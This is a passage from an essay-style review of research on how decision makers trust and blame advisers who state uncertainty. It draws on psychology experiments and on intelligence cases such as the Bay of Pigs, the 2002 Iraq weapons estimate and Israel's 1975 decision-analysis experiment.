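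Participants took the advice more often when it came with an interval in 11 of the 12 experiments. The difference was usually small, and it was statistically significant in seven. In the largest experiment, with 3,842 people, the share of choices that went to the model rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. In another, where participants guessed how 100 people had answered survey questions, it rose from 34.8% to about 41%. A 75% interval and a wider 95% interval worked equally well in that experiment, so people seem to have cared more about having an interval than about its width.

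Part of the effect seems to come from people discovering that their own guess is implausible. The table separates participants whose first guess fell inside the adviser's interval from those whose guess fell outside.

| What participants predicted | Guess inside, no interval shown | Guess inside, interval shown | Guess outside, no interval shown | Guess outside, interval shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
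| Football points (share of choices that went to the adviser) | 23.6% | 26.5% | 56.2% | 60.5% |
| Baseball hits, with random advice (same measure) | 26.2% | 28.0% | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| Survey answers, with a 95% interval (same measure) | 31.7% | 28.2% | 36.3% | 46.3% |
| US Covid deaths by August 2020 (weight given to the advice, where 0 ignores it and 1 adopts it) | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

In the Covid experiment, people whose guess already lay inside the interval gave the advice significantly less weight when they could see the interval. Similarly, a minister who privately expects a highway to take four years might give less weight to "five years, and probably between two and eight" than to "five years" alone, because the range leaves room to keep expecting four.

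An interval also made bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball experiment, some participants received sound advice and others received advice that the researchers had distorted by five to eight hits. People followed the sound advice about eight percentage points more often, but adding an interval increased their use of the distorted advice at least as much. Decision makers should therefore not treat a range as a sign that the adviser is competent.

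The sports and Covid experiments concern the future, but advisers also report present facts that nobody can measure exactly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* describes experiments on such facts with 5,780 participants, four conducted online and one in the field on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment figure was 1,484,000. Some people also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

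Trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The range made no significant difference to trust in the number, and it left trust in the writers of the report unchanged (4.58 against 4.55). The verbal statement lowered trust in the writers to 4.19, but this drop did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment.

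In that second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range had little effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Readers who know little about unemployment statistics cannot tell whether a range of 142,000 is wide, but a finance ministry official might respond differently.

Climate projections give similar results. Gaertig and Simmons cite experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted scientists' projections of temperature and sea level more when the estimate came with a 90% interval. These findings, like those on unemployment and football, concern ranges for quantities, while the 57% chance for the Cubs is a single probability. None of this research covers an adviser who gives a range for a probability, such as a "10% to 30%" chance of a coup.

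### Why confidence still persuades

Older research, by contrast, seems to show that people favor confident advisers. Price and Stone found that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge even when an adviser's record gives them reason not to, a habit they called the confidence heuristic. Radzevick and Moore found that people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

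Separating the adviser's manner from the content of the advice resolves part of the conflict. An adviser can say "there is a 57% chance" with complete confidence, and the 2018 studies suggest that combining a confident manner with an uncertain estimate works well. But precision is part of the content, so this distinction doesn't explain the preference for precise estimates.

Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, propose that people want a single figure when they think the answer is knowable and a range when they think chance plays a large part. In their first study, 299 people compared a financial adviser who predicted that an investment would grow to $6,000 with one who predicted $5,000 to $7,000. They also judged contractors' bids and climate projections. The more random people thought the outcome was, the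 more they favoured the range, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

A correlation doesn't show which belief influences the other, so the later studies changed how people saw the same kind of question. In one, 199 participants rated people who had estimated the total points in a basketball game. Half the estimates were for a game played three days earlier, and half were for a game to be played that night. Participants gave better ratings for narrower estimates of the earlier game, but for that night's game they preferred estimates that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

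This could explain why the same minister might demand a single figure for how many tanks a neighbouring army has, yet accept a range for how many will cross the border. It may also help explain Obama's irritation over Abbottabad. Bin Laden either lived in the compound or did not, so a spread of estimates could look like a lack of knowledge rather than an honest account of chance. That is speculative, since Rude and colleagues studied ranges for quantities and their participants were members of the public.

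Uncertain advice may also disappoint people when it comes without a recommendation. Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020) found that people think less of experts who leave the decision to them (*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*). Intelligence analysts can't easily avoid this, because they are supposed to inform policy makers without steering them. A minister who seems annoyed by an estimate of "about 40%" may actually be annoyed that it came without advice about what to do.

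### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Confidence can hurt credibility once people are able to compare it with the facts. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

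That reversal is reasonable. Suppose a decision maker is 80% sure that an adviser is good. If good advisers are wrong 5% of the time when they say they are "95% sure", and poor advisers are wrong 30% of the time, one error should lower that trust to 40%. If good advisers are wrong 40% of the time when they say they are "60% sure", and poor advisers 50% of the time, one error should lower it only to 76%. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that whom people believed depended on whether a witness had been more confident when right than when wrong, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it.

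In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) studied advisers rather than witnesses. In their first study, 184 participants, mostly students, estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, such as 65%. Participants could revise their estimates before learning the true weight. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, with one prize for every 20 participants.

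Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. Two were about 95% confident on average and two about 30%. Within each pair, one adviser was right about the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five. Participants then saw five more photographs with advice but no confidence level or feedback, so the researchers could test how much influence the adviser still had.

Confidence helped the accurate adviser, but participants gave low credibility ratings to the confident adviser who had been wrong. This case was very easy to judge because participants had overwhelming evidence against the confident adviser, far more than a minister gets from one coup. If an adviser's 95% confidence were justified, the chance of five separate errors in a row would be about 1 in 3 million. For an adviser who was 30% confident, it would be about 1 in 6.

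Sah and colleagues' second study is more worrying for governments. When participants could not see how accurate the advisers had been, or had to pay to find out, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's performance data when the adviser sounded more confident, so confidence can make an adviser's mistakes less likely to be discovered. When estimates take decades to resolve, nobody can check them against the outcome in the meantime, and confident advisers may keep their advantage throughout.

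Decision makers may also be less likely to lose trust in an overconfident adviser who showed confidence through manner rather than words. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared spoken and unspoken expressions of confidence. Meikle told the Mendoza College of Business (2018) that overconfident candidates who showed their confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after participants learned the truth. One plausible reason is that an outcome can contradict a written "95%" but not a firm voice or an upright posture. Advisers who brief in person could therefore gain from appearing certain while keeping their stated probabilities modest.

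### Learning from a record of forecasts

Most advisers' records are much less extreme than five straight errors. Three of Gaertig and Simmons's baseball experiments tested how people respond to a more ordinary mix of successes and failures. Some participants first saw an adviser's predictions for 15 recent games next to the results. They then received new advice in the same format, with or without a 90% interval.

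In two of the three experiments, seeing the adviser's record made people four to five percentage points less likely to follow the advice. In one, the adviser was a statistical model that was more accurate than the participants, so avoiding its advice cost them money on average. In the other, the adviser's predictions were random, so the caution was sensible. In the third experiment, seeing the record made people nine points more likely to follow the advice, but they had no other information about how many hits teams usually get, so they may have been learning as much about baseball as about the adviser.

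The track record did not significantly change the effect of intervals in any of the three experiments. Even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals have a 79% chance of missing at least once in 15 games. Seeing occasional misses apparently did not turn people against intervals. But participants saw all the misses before they had risked anything, and they received no feedback after choosing. People may react more strongly after losing money by following an adviser.

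In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave people single probabilities, with feedback after every decision. In the first experiment, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of the chance of rain in Australia. After each forecast they said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the forecasting system from 1 to 7. In the second, 175 people played loan officers and saw the chance that each borrower would repay. They gained or lost five or ten cents of real money on each loan they approved or refused.

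Different groups saw different versions of the system. In the original version, the stated chances differed from the true frequencies by about nine percentage points on average for rain and six for loans. The calibrated version reduced both errors to less than one point. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between these two versions. Only a version that paired the probabilities with random outcomes received distinctly lower ratings.

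Twenty forecasts are far too few to show the difference clearly, so participants had good reason not to notice it. Suppose that events a good adviser calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, while events a poor adviser calls 80% likely happen 71% of the time. By the method used earlier for coups, it would take about 140 such forecasts to favour the good adviser by 20 to 1. The experiments also had only 30 to 35 people in each group, so they could have missed a small effect on trust.

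People do respond to larger differences in quality. Nizri and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues in which trust grew over time for AI systems that were right at least 70% of the time and fell for less accurate ones. A decision maker may therefore learn fairly quickly that an adviser is often wrong, but take much longer to learn that the adviser's "80%" should have been "70%".

Advisers have some room to exaggerate. Earlier research suggests that people often treat a stated 90% as if it were lower, so Nizri and colleagues tested forecasts that pushed calibrated probabilities further towards the extremes to compensate. Participants' decisions followed these forecasts more closely than the plain calibrated ones, and trust did not fall. An adviser who did the same could get more attention for a warning, but the stated probabilities would no longer match how often events happened,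 and a longer record would eventually show the mismatch.

### False alarms

A calibrated adviser who warns about unlikely disasters will give many false alarms. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that a coup has a 30% chance of happening. Such warnings come true 30% of the time from a good adviser, but only 5% of the time from a poor one who exaggerates. If the minister starts out 80% sure that the adviser is good, one false alarm should lower that to about 75%.

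Five false alarms in a row should lower trust in the adviser to about 46%, even though a good adviser has a one-in-six chance of that many in a row. If a sixth warning then came true, trust should rise to 84%, higher than where it started. One correct warning offsets almost six false alarms because an exaggerating adviser's warnings come true much less often than a good adviser's.

A warning without a probability is harder to judge fairly. If the minister takes it to mean a 90% chance, and thinks poor advisers' warnings are wrong half the time, a single false alarm should cut trust in the adviser from 80% to 44%. But the adviser may have meant 30%. Stating the figure would prevent that misunderstanding, at least for a minister who remembers it and reasons this way.

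The rain experiment is a limited test of how people react in practice. In about a fifth of the forecasts, the more likely outcome did not occur. Some of these errors were false alarms and others were unexpected rain. Trust at the end did not differ significantly from trust at the start, so repeated errors did not make it collapse. However, everyone saw probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether a plain forecast of "rain" would have lost more trust. Reactions to a wrong rain forecast are also a poor guide to how a government would react after evacuating an embassy unnecessarily.

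Fear of losing credibility can also lead advisers to withhold useful advice. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied an investment game in which a leader had private information about returns and could recommend investing. Leaders protected their credibility by not recommending some investments that could have been profitable. Similarly, an intelligence chief who fears raising a false alarm might not report a threat with a 10% probability. If so, a decision maker who punishes every false alarm will hear fewer warnings, including some worth acting on.

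### Estimates that change

An adviser who changes an estimate before the outcome is known, as forecasters of AI progress often do, can look unreliable even if each estimate was sound when given. We can calculate how much movement to expect from a calibrated adviser. If the first estimate is p, the squares of all the changes in probability, including the final jump to 0% or 100% when the outcome is known, should add up to p × (1 − p) on average.

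If an adviser's first estimate is 30%, the squared changes in the estimate should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. For an adviser who never revises the estimate, the only change comes when the outcome is known. Its square is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, which average 0.21 when weighted by their probabilities of 30% and 70%. An adviser who revises often makes smaller changes, but the average total is the same. This follows from the rule that advisers who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now.

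| Successive estimates, ending with the outcome | Total squared movement |
|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 20%, no coup | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.17 |
| 30%, 70%, 20%, 80%, no coup | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.41 |

The first adviser changed direction but moved no more than the evidence would normally justify. The second moved almost seven times the expected amount. A calibrated adviser would move that much at most 15% of the time, so a minister could reasonably suspect the second adviser of overreacting to news. Several such records would be much stronger evidence of overreaction.

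The most direct evidence on how people react to contradictory information comes from a randomised trial on Covid vaccines, reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran it online in November 2020, before figures for the vaccines' effectiveness were widely known. The 328 British participants imagined hearing a government representative announce a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections.

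All participants then imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and finding that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective. They rated their trust in the representative, and how likely they were to get vaccinated, before and after this news.

Before the news, the group that heard the uncertain message and the group that heard the certain one reported almost identical trust and willingness to be vaccinated, although Batteux and colleagues had expected the uncertain message to do worse. After the news, both groups lost trust, but the group that had heard the certain message lost more. Its trust ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower than the other group's, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 0.55.

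Willingness to be vaccinated also fell more in that group, but the final difference between the groups was smaller and could be due to chance (p = .07). Batteux and colleagues had found a similar pattern in finance, where people lost trust in forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty but did not withdraw their investments. Trust in an adviser can apparently fall more than willingness to follow the advice.

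The true figure of 40% was outside the cautious representative's range, so both representatives had been wrong. Some of the difference in trust was probably deserved, because the confident representative had promised more and given no hint that the figure might change. The trial also can't separate the effect of the range from the effects of the explanation and softer promises in the cautious message. Jenkins and colleagues found no clear advantage for bare probability ranges over single numbers after an unlikely event, so it is plausible that the explanation accounted for much of the difference in trust.

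Vaguer admissions of doubt may damage trust more. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier study of a hypothetical pandemic in which trust and willingness to be vaccinated both fell when officials said they were "not sure exactly how effective" a vaccine would be. This matches the finding that people think less of advisers who say they are "not sure", and it suggests that officials should say what the evidence supports and explain why it doesn't support a more precise claim.

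The trial simulated a week's delay in a few minutes, and participants were not offered a vaccine. After a real delay, some people would have forgotten the first announcement, while others would have heard about the contradiction repeatedly in the news. The trial also tested only one contradiction, and a government that revises its estimate every month might lose the goodwill it gained by being candid at first.

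Evidence from the real vaccination campaigns is weaker but points in a similar direction. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 61% felt officials had left out key information, including about uncertainties and harms, and about 91% blamed messages they could not understand. People who already distrusted the vaccines may have blamed the communication afterwards, so the survey can't show that franker messages would have changed their minds. It does suggest that giving a range will not help an adviser much if the audience cannot understand it.

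## How intelligence advisers were judged after failures

Most participants in the experiments were students or members of the public, and the advisers they judged were usually imaginary. But presidents, legislators and official commissions have also judged real advisers after serious mistakes. In the United States, the military chiefs who assessed the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 described its chances too vaguely, while the agencies that assessed Iraq's weapons in 2002 sounded too certain.

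### The Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether the plan would work. They gave their evaluation on 3 February in the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, which the Office of the Historian reproduces.

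The Chiefs expected the exiles to survive the first attacks, because the Cuban army had no experience of coordinated offensives. According to extracts published by the A-Mark Foundation, they also warned that the army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless Cubans rose up or substantial reinforcements arrived. Overall, they judged that the plan had a "fair chance of ultimate success".

Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later compared "fair" to a grade of C on a test. As he remembered it, the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. Fifteen years after the invasion, he was still troubled that he had not insisted on percentages. Friedman shows that other people understood "fair chance" in different ways. McNamara recalled knowing that the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work. David Shoup, who had sat with the Chiefs as commandant of the Marine Corps, thought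 the plan "should have accomplished the mission". The CIA quoted the phrase in a briefing paper that argued for the invasion, and Kennedy concluded that the Chiefs had endorsed it.

The operation's two stages may have caused part of the confusion. According to an Office of the Historian *Memorandum for the Record*, a witness told the inquiry into the failure that the Chiefs had given the force a "reasonable chance" of getting established ashore, with ultimate success depending on uprisings. If the landing had a 75% chance of working and an uprising would then follow 40% of the time, the chance of overthrowing Castro was only 30%. A reader thinking about the landing could honestly remember a favourable report.

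After the invasion collapsed, Kennedy complained that the Joint Chiefs had approved it without questioning it. In June 1961 he appointed a retired general, Maxwell Taylor, as his own military representative. Two days later he sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a memorandum on how the Chiefs should advise him. The memorandum appears in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. Both steps can reasonably be seen as signs of lost trust.

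If the Chiefs had written "30%", they would have rated failure more likely than success, so the failure should have slightly raised Kennedy's opinion of their judgement. He could not have wondered afterwards why nobody had warned him, though he might still have ordered the invasion. McNamara supported it despite his doubts because he thought the United States would get no better opportunity to remove Castro.

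This defence of the Chiefs relies on memories formed after the failure. Fischhoff's participants remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were, and Gray and McNamara may have done the same. Because the Chiefs used a vague phrase, nobody can now check whether Kennedy ignored their warning or they became pessimistic only in retrospect.

Even a percentage would have left room for dispute, because the plan changed. The February evaluation concerned a landing near the town of Trinidad, but the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, in an area called Zapata. Another Office of the Historian *Memorandum for the Record* quotes McNamara telling the inquiry that the Chiefs had considered the plan "marginal" both before and after the changes, but still wanted to try it. He also said that the Chiefs never learned of one important modification. It is unfair to judge an adviser's 30% estimate for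 one plan by the outcome of another, so the Chiefs needed to state the assumptions behind their estimate as well as the number.

### The estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They stated with high confidence that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They were more careful about nuclear weapons, judging that Iraq did not have one yet but "probably" would by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion in 2003, a large search found no stockpiles, and the searchers concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

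The estimate was not unanimous, and the agencies recorded their disagreements in it.

| What most agencies judged | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|
| Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort |
| Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau thought the tubes were probably for something else |
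| A small unmanned aircraft was probably meant to deliver biological weapons | Air Force intelligence thought its main role was reconnaissance |
| Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons | None |

The dissenters turned out to be right, but nobody dissented from the most confident claim. Disagreement between advisers can show a decision maker that a judgement is uncertain, but agreement is weaker evidence that the judgement is sound, because all the agencies may be relying on the same poor sources.

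The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements about Iraq's weapons either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, and that the agencies had not properly explained their uncertainty to policymakers. A commentary on the Senate report in OODA Loop (2004) criticised the CIA for presenting "informed guesswork as established fact" based on a few unreliable sources. In 2005 a presidential commission said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about the weapons.

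The committee also criticised what it called layering, which means building one assessment on another without carrying the doubts forward. If a conclusion depends on three independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%, but an analyst who treats each assumption as settled can sound certain of the conclusion.

These criticisms are fairer than blame for the outcome alone, because layering and reliance on weak sources would have been faults even if soldiers had found the weapons. But in that case there would probably have been no such investigation, and the investigators already knew the weapons were missing when they decided which doubts the analysts should have taken seriously.

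The agencies' public version was harder to defend. The unclassified paper they released the same month left out many of the secret estimate's qualifications, and the Senate committee concluded that this had misrepresented their views to the public. The secret estimate showed which agencies dissented and why. The public paper said that some specialists thought the aluminium tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but did not name their agencies.

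### Exaggeration and vagueness as defences

Friedman considers two ways an analyst who expects unfair blame could avoid it. The analyst could overstate the worst case, so that nobody can complain of not being warned, or choose words vague enough to reinterpret once the outcome is known. "Fair chance" could have worked in the second way, since Gray could call it a warning after a failure and could presumably have called it an endorsement after a success.

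Friedman distinguishes analysts who fear unjustified criticism from those who want to escape criticism they deserve. The first motive is not purely selfish, because analysts who unfairly lose their colleagues' trust also become less useful to them. After talking to hundreds of practitioners, he came to think the desire to escape deserved criticism was uncommon among ordinary analysts and more typical of senior officials and pundits.

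Exaggerating a threat gives advisers little protection from blame if a government acts on the warning and someone then checks it. False alarms often attract little attention because nobody looks for the missing threat. But after invading Iraq, the United States sent more than a thousand people to search for the weapons, which tested the agencies' estimate thoroughly.

Vagueness also served the Joint Chiefs badly, but one case is not enough to tell how often that happens, so Friedman examined the history of perceived intelligence failures in addition to running his survey experiment. Heard, the CIA officer who reviewed Friedman's book, thinks this history shows that intelligence advisers were blamed about as much for neglecting uncertainty as for being too specific.

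That finding is evidence against the belief that only precise estimates attract blame, but it does not show that precision is safer. If analysts made 1,000 mistaken estimates, 900 vague and 100 precise, and critics attacked 50 of each kind, a precise estimate would have a 50% chance of being attacked and a vague one less than 6%. Friedman himself says that foreign policy analysts are usually vague, so this is a serious problem. A review of perceived failures also leaves out the mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the cases where a defence worked best.

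It is also unclear which cases such a review should include. In *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, Gomez (2025) questions whether every surprise attack should be called an intelligence failure, and whether people now use the term for problems outside the agencies' responsibilities. A broader definition would include more cases in which the analysts had little chance of being right, and could change how much of the blame falls on vague estimates and how much on precise ones.

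### The politics of blame

Heard mainly objects that Friedman's book is "curiously devoid" of the competition and politics in foreign policy. Policymakers also have to consider earlier commitments, rivalries between departments and public opinion at home. An estimate of the odds can help them, but it doesn't determine what they do. Heard thinks many of the habits Friedman calls pathologies result naturally from these pressures.

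One habit is comparing a policy only with its alternatives, without asking how likely it is to succeed. McNamara, for example, thought the invasion of Cuba was unlikely to work but better than any later opportunity. Friedman would want him to ask whether a 30% chance of success justified invading. Heard replies that governments rarely reconsider a whole policy like this.

Giving a number protects advisers from one unfair accusation, but a politician who needs someone to blame can usually find another complaint. If the Chiefs had written "30%", Kennedy could not have accused them of promising success, but he could have asked why they had not opposed the plan more forcefully.

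Heard also notes that Friedman wants analysts to write "75%" rather than "70 to 85 percent", and considers this more radical than what most supporters of numerical probabilities want. Neither the Chiefs nor the analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate gave probability ranges for their main judgements, so their treatment cannot show whether a range would have protected them better than a single number.

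Political pressure can also shift much of the blame from advisers to the people they advised. *Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald, 2006) describes the dispute over whether senior officials had pressured or intimidated analysts into finding that Iraq had banned weapons. The Senate committee and the presidential commission both reported finding no evidence that analysts had changed their judgements under such pressure.

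Analysts can feel pressure to sound more certain than the evidence allows even if nobody asks them to. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) points out that intelligence agencies risk becoming irrelevant if policymakers doubt that the agencies offer any special insight. An analyst who keeps answering "we don't know" may be right each time and still lose policymakers' attention.

### Probabilities for Israeli leaders

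A government can reduce vagueness by asking for numbers, but its leaders may not use them. In *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe their attempt to brief ministers with probabilities. Zvi Lanir ran a new research centre in the Israeli foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist at the Hebrew University.

Israeli intelligence had failed to foresee the 1973 war, in which more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died, and confidence in the intelligence services was low. In early 1975 the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, was trying to broker an agreement between Israel and Egypt. The CIA warned of dire consequences if the talks failed, and Israeli military intelligence generally agreed. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted an independent analysis.

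Lanir and Kahneman listed 22 events that might worry a leader, such as all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. They defined each event precisely enough that anyone could later tell whether it had happened. Nineteen people then estimated the chance of each event by the end of the year, first if the talks succeeded and then if they failed in any of four ways. They were intelligence analysts, academics and officials from outside the negotiations. Each interview took about three hours, and Lanir and Kahneman summarised the answers in fewer than 2,000 words.

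The respondents judged that 12 of the events did not depend on the talks at all. They agreed that the most important consequence of the talks failing was a higher risk of war. When the ministry's director-general read how much the risk of war with Syria would rise, he replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Kahneman was shocked. If another war killed as many soldiers as the last one, raising the risk by ten percentage points would mean 230 more deaths on average.

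Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder. The written reasons for an estimate may therefore influence a minister more than the estimate itself.

This account covers only two readers and comes from the people who wrote the report, so it is weak evidence about leaders in general. It also conflicts with the survey of officials at the National War College, whose views did change when the stated chance of a successful rescue changed. Officials may pay more attention to probabilities when a short scenario contains little else. Allon and his director-general already had strong views about the negotiations and many other sources of advice.

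They were perhaps right not to rely on the numbers. Lanir and Kahneman returned to the report decades later and judged its central estimates "profoundly flawed". The figures were implausibly close to 50%. The respondents also seemed to have answered the easier question of whether failed talks would directly cause each event. They said failed talks would make war more likely, but not that they would make the Jordanian or Saudi regime more likely to fall, although a war would surely have threatened both.

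The size of that second mistake depends on the figures. Suppose failed talks would raise the chance of war from 10% to 20%, and a regime would have a 40% chance of falling if there were a war and a 10% chance if there weren't. Failed talks would then raise the regime's overall chance of falling from 13% to 16%. The respondents should have noticed the connection, but a three-point change would be hard to detect in the averages of 19 people.

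Lanir and Kahneman still think leaders could use such estimates to notice change. They compare a regular report to the dials in a cockpit, which the pilot watches for unexpected movement. If the same experts put the chance of war at 20% one month and 35% the next, a minister should ask why, even if neither figure is accurate. But a minister who treats ten points as a small difference might overlook that rise too.

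### From one error to its opposite

In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers argue that blame after a failure often makes agencies replace one kind of error with another. Critics accused American agencies of failing to connect the dots after the September 11 attacks, and then of connecting too many after Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong".

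Suppose analysts must decide which of 100 authoritarian governments are unstable, and half of them are. Stable and unstable governments often look alike, so the analysts can miss fewer crises only by raising more false alarms. The table shows the results if the evidence for each group follows a bell curve and the two curves overlap heavily. In the last row, the curves overlap less because the analysts are better at telling the groups apart.

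| Analysts' policy | Unstable governments identified (of 50) | Stable governments wrongly flagged (of 50) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only on strong evidence | 15 | 3 | 38 |
| Warn on moderate evidence | 35 | 15 | 30 |
| Warn on weak evidence | 47 | 35 | 38 |
| Warn on moderate evidence, with better analysis | 42 | 8 | 16 |

Critics who punish the analysts for missing 35 crises can push them from the first row to the third. The analysts will then miss only three crises but raise 35 false alarms, making just as many errors in total without having learned anything about which governments are unstable. Threats of blame do not give them the better evidence or methods they need to reach the last row.

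It is uncertain whether this explains the Iraq estimate. The commentary in OODA Loop suggests that the CIA learned the lesson of September 11 "too well". The timing fits, and analysts also remembered learning after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was further along than they had thought. But the layering and unreliable sources that the Senate committee criticised could have produced the same estimate even if analysts had not feared missing a threat. The testimony for a shift the other way is more direct, since Michael Morell said that his work on Iraq had made him more cautious about Abbottabad.

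Reforms can go through the same cycle. After September 11 the agencies came under pressure to share more information, and critics faulted the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a shared network. In 2010 an army private copied a huge number of files from it and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA's decision then looked wise. The risk of a leak had been part of the decision from the start, but critics gave it much more weight after one happened.

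An adviser who gives a probability can partly avoid choosing between misses and false alarms. If the analyst reports a 30% chance of a coup, the minister decides whether that is high enough to evacuate an embassy. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to separate estimates from values in this way. A minister who hates false alarms and one who fears missing a crisis could then act differently on the same estimate, and neither would have reason to push the analyst's number up or down.

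### Judging process and long-run accuracy

Decision makers can judge advisers by how they gathered evidence and reasoned instead of blaming them for a bad outcome. This approach, called process accountability, protects analysts who were careful but unlucky. But it can turn into box-ticking, because an agency can hold every required review without becoming more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers warn that agencies under constant attack tend to create offices that show their commitment to reform and achieve little else.

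Their answer is to test whether an agency's procedures improve accuracy over many forecasts. The agency would score its analysts' probabilities and use the scores to evaluate its recruitment, training and methods of combining opinions. They also want politicians of both parties to accept the measures in advance, and rival groups of experts to agree on tests that could prove either side wrong. Otherwise people will keep demanding stronger evidence for estimates they dislike than for those they like.

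Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how much accuracy agencies could gain, and that their curves illustrating the benefits are speculative. They argue that agencies should try anyway, since a program costing millions would pay for itself if it made a failure costing billions even slightly less likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser are similarly optimistic about judging policymakers. They argue in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* that researchers can objectively assess one part of foreign policy competence, which they call relative foresight.

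*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) shows the need for better records. Friedman collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges in Europe and North America. The officials came from more than 40 countries that belong to NATO or work with it. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some concerned future events.

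Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. They also erred more often by believing false statements than by rejecting true ones. Among the numerical answers, statements officials called 10% likely were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, compared with 33 points at 90%.

The average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better, and 68% of the officials did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The officials could usually tell which statements were more likely to be true, so their main problem was being too certain. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

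Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about this bias scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). That is a useful gain for so little effort, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%.

These were quick survey answers, so they measure intuition and not the quality of finished intelligence reports. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the opposite problem, underconfidence. The Canadians had more time and worked on subjects they knew, and they may also have been more afraid of blame. The officials in Friedman's survey answered anonymously and received feedback privately, so the survey cannot show how certain they would sound in a report that a minister might later hold against them.

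If an official's unprepared "90%" is right only 58% of the time, a minister should expect it to be wrong about four times in ten. Dismissing the adviser after one such error may achieve nothing, because the replacement will probably be just as overconfident. Measuring and correcting the overconfidence would be more useful, but American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, fearing that the results would expose analysts to excessive criticism. Without those data, critics have little to judge the agencies by except their most famous failures.

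## How scientists and economists were judged by courts and inquiries

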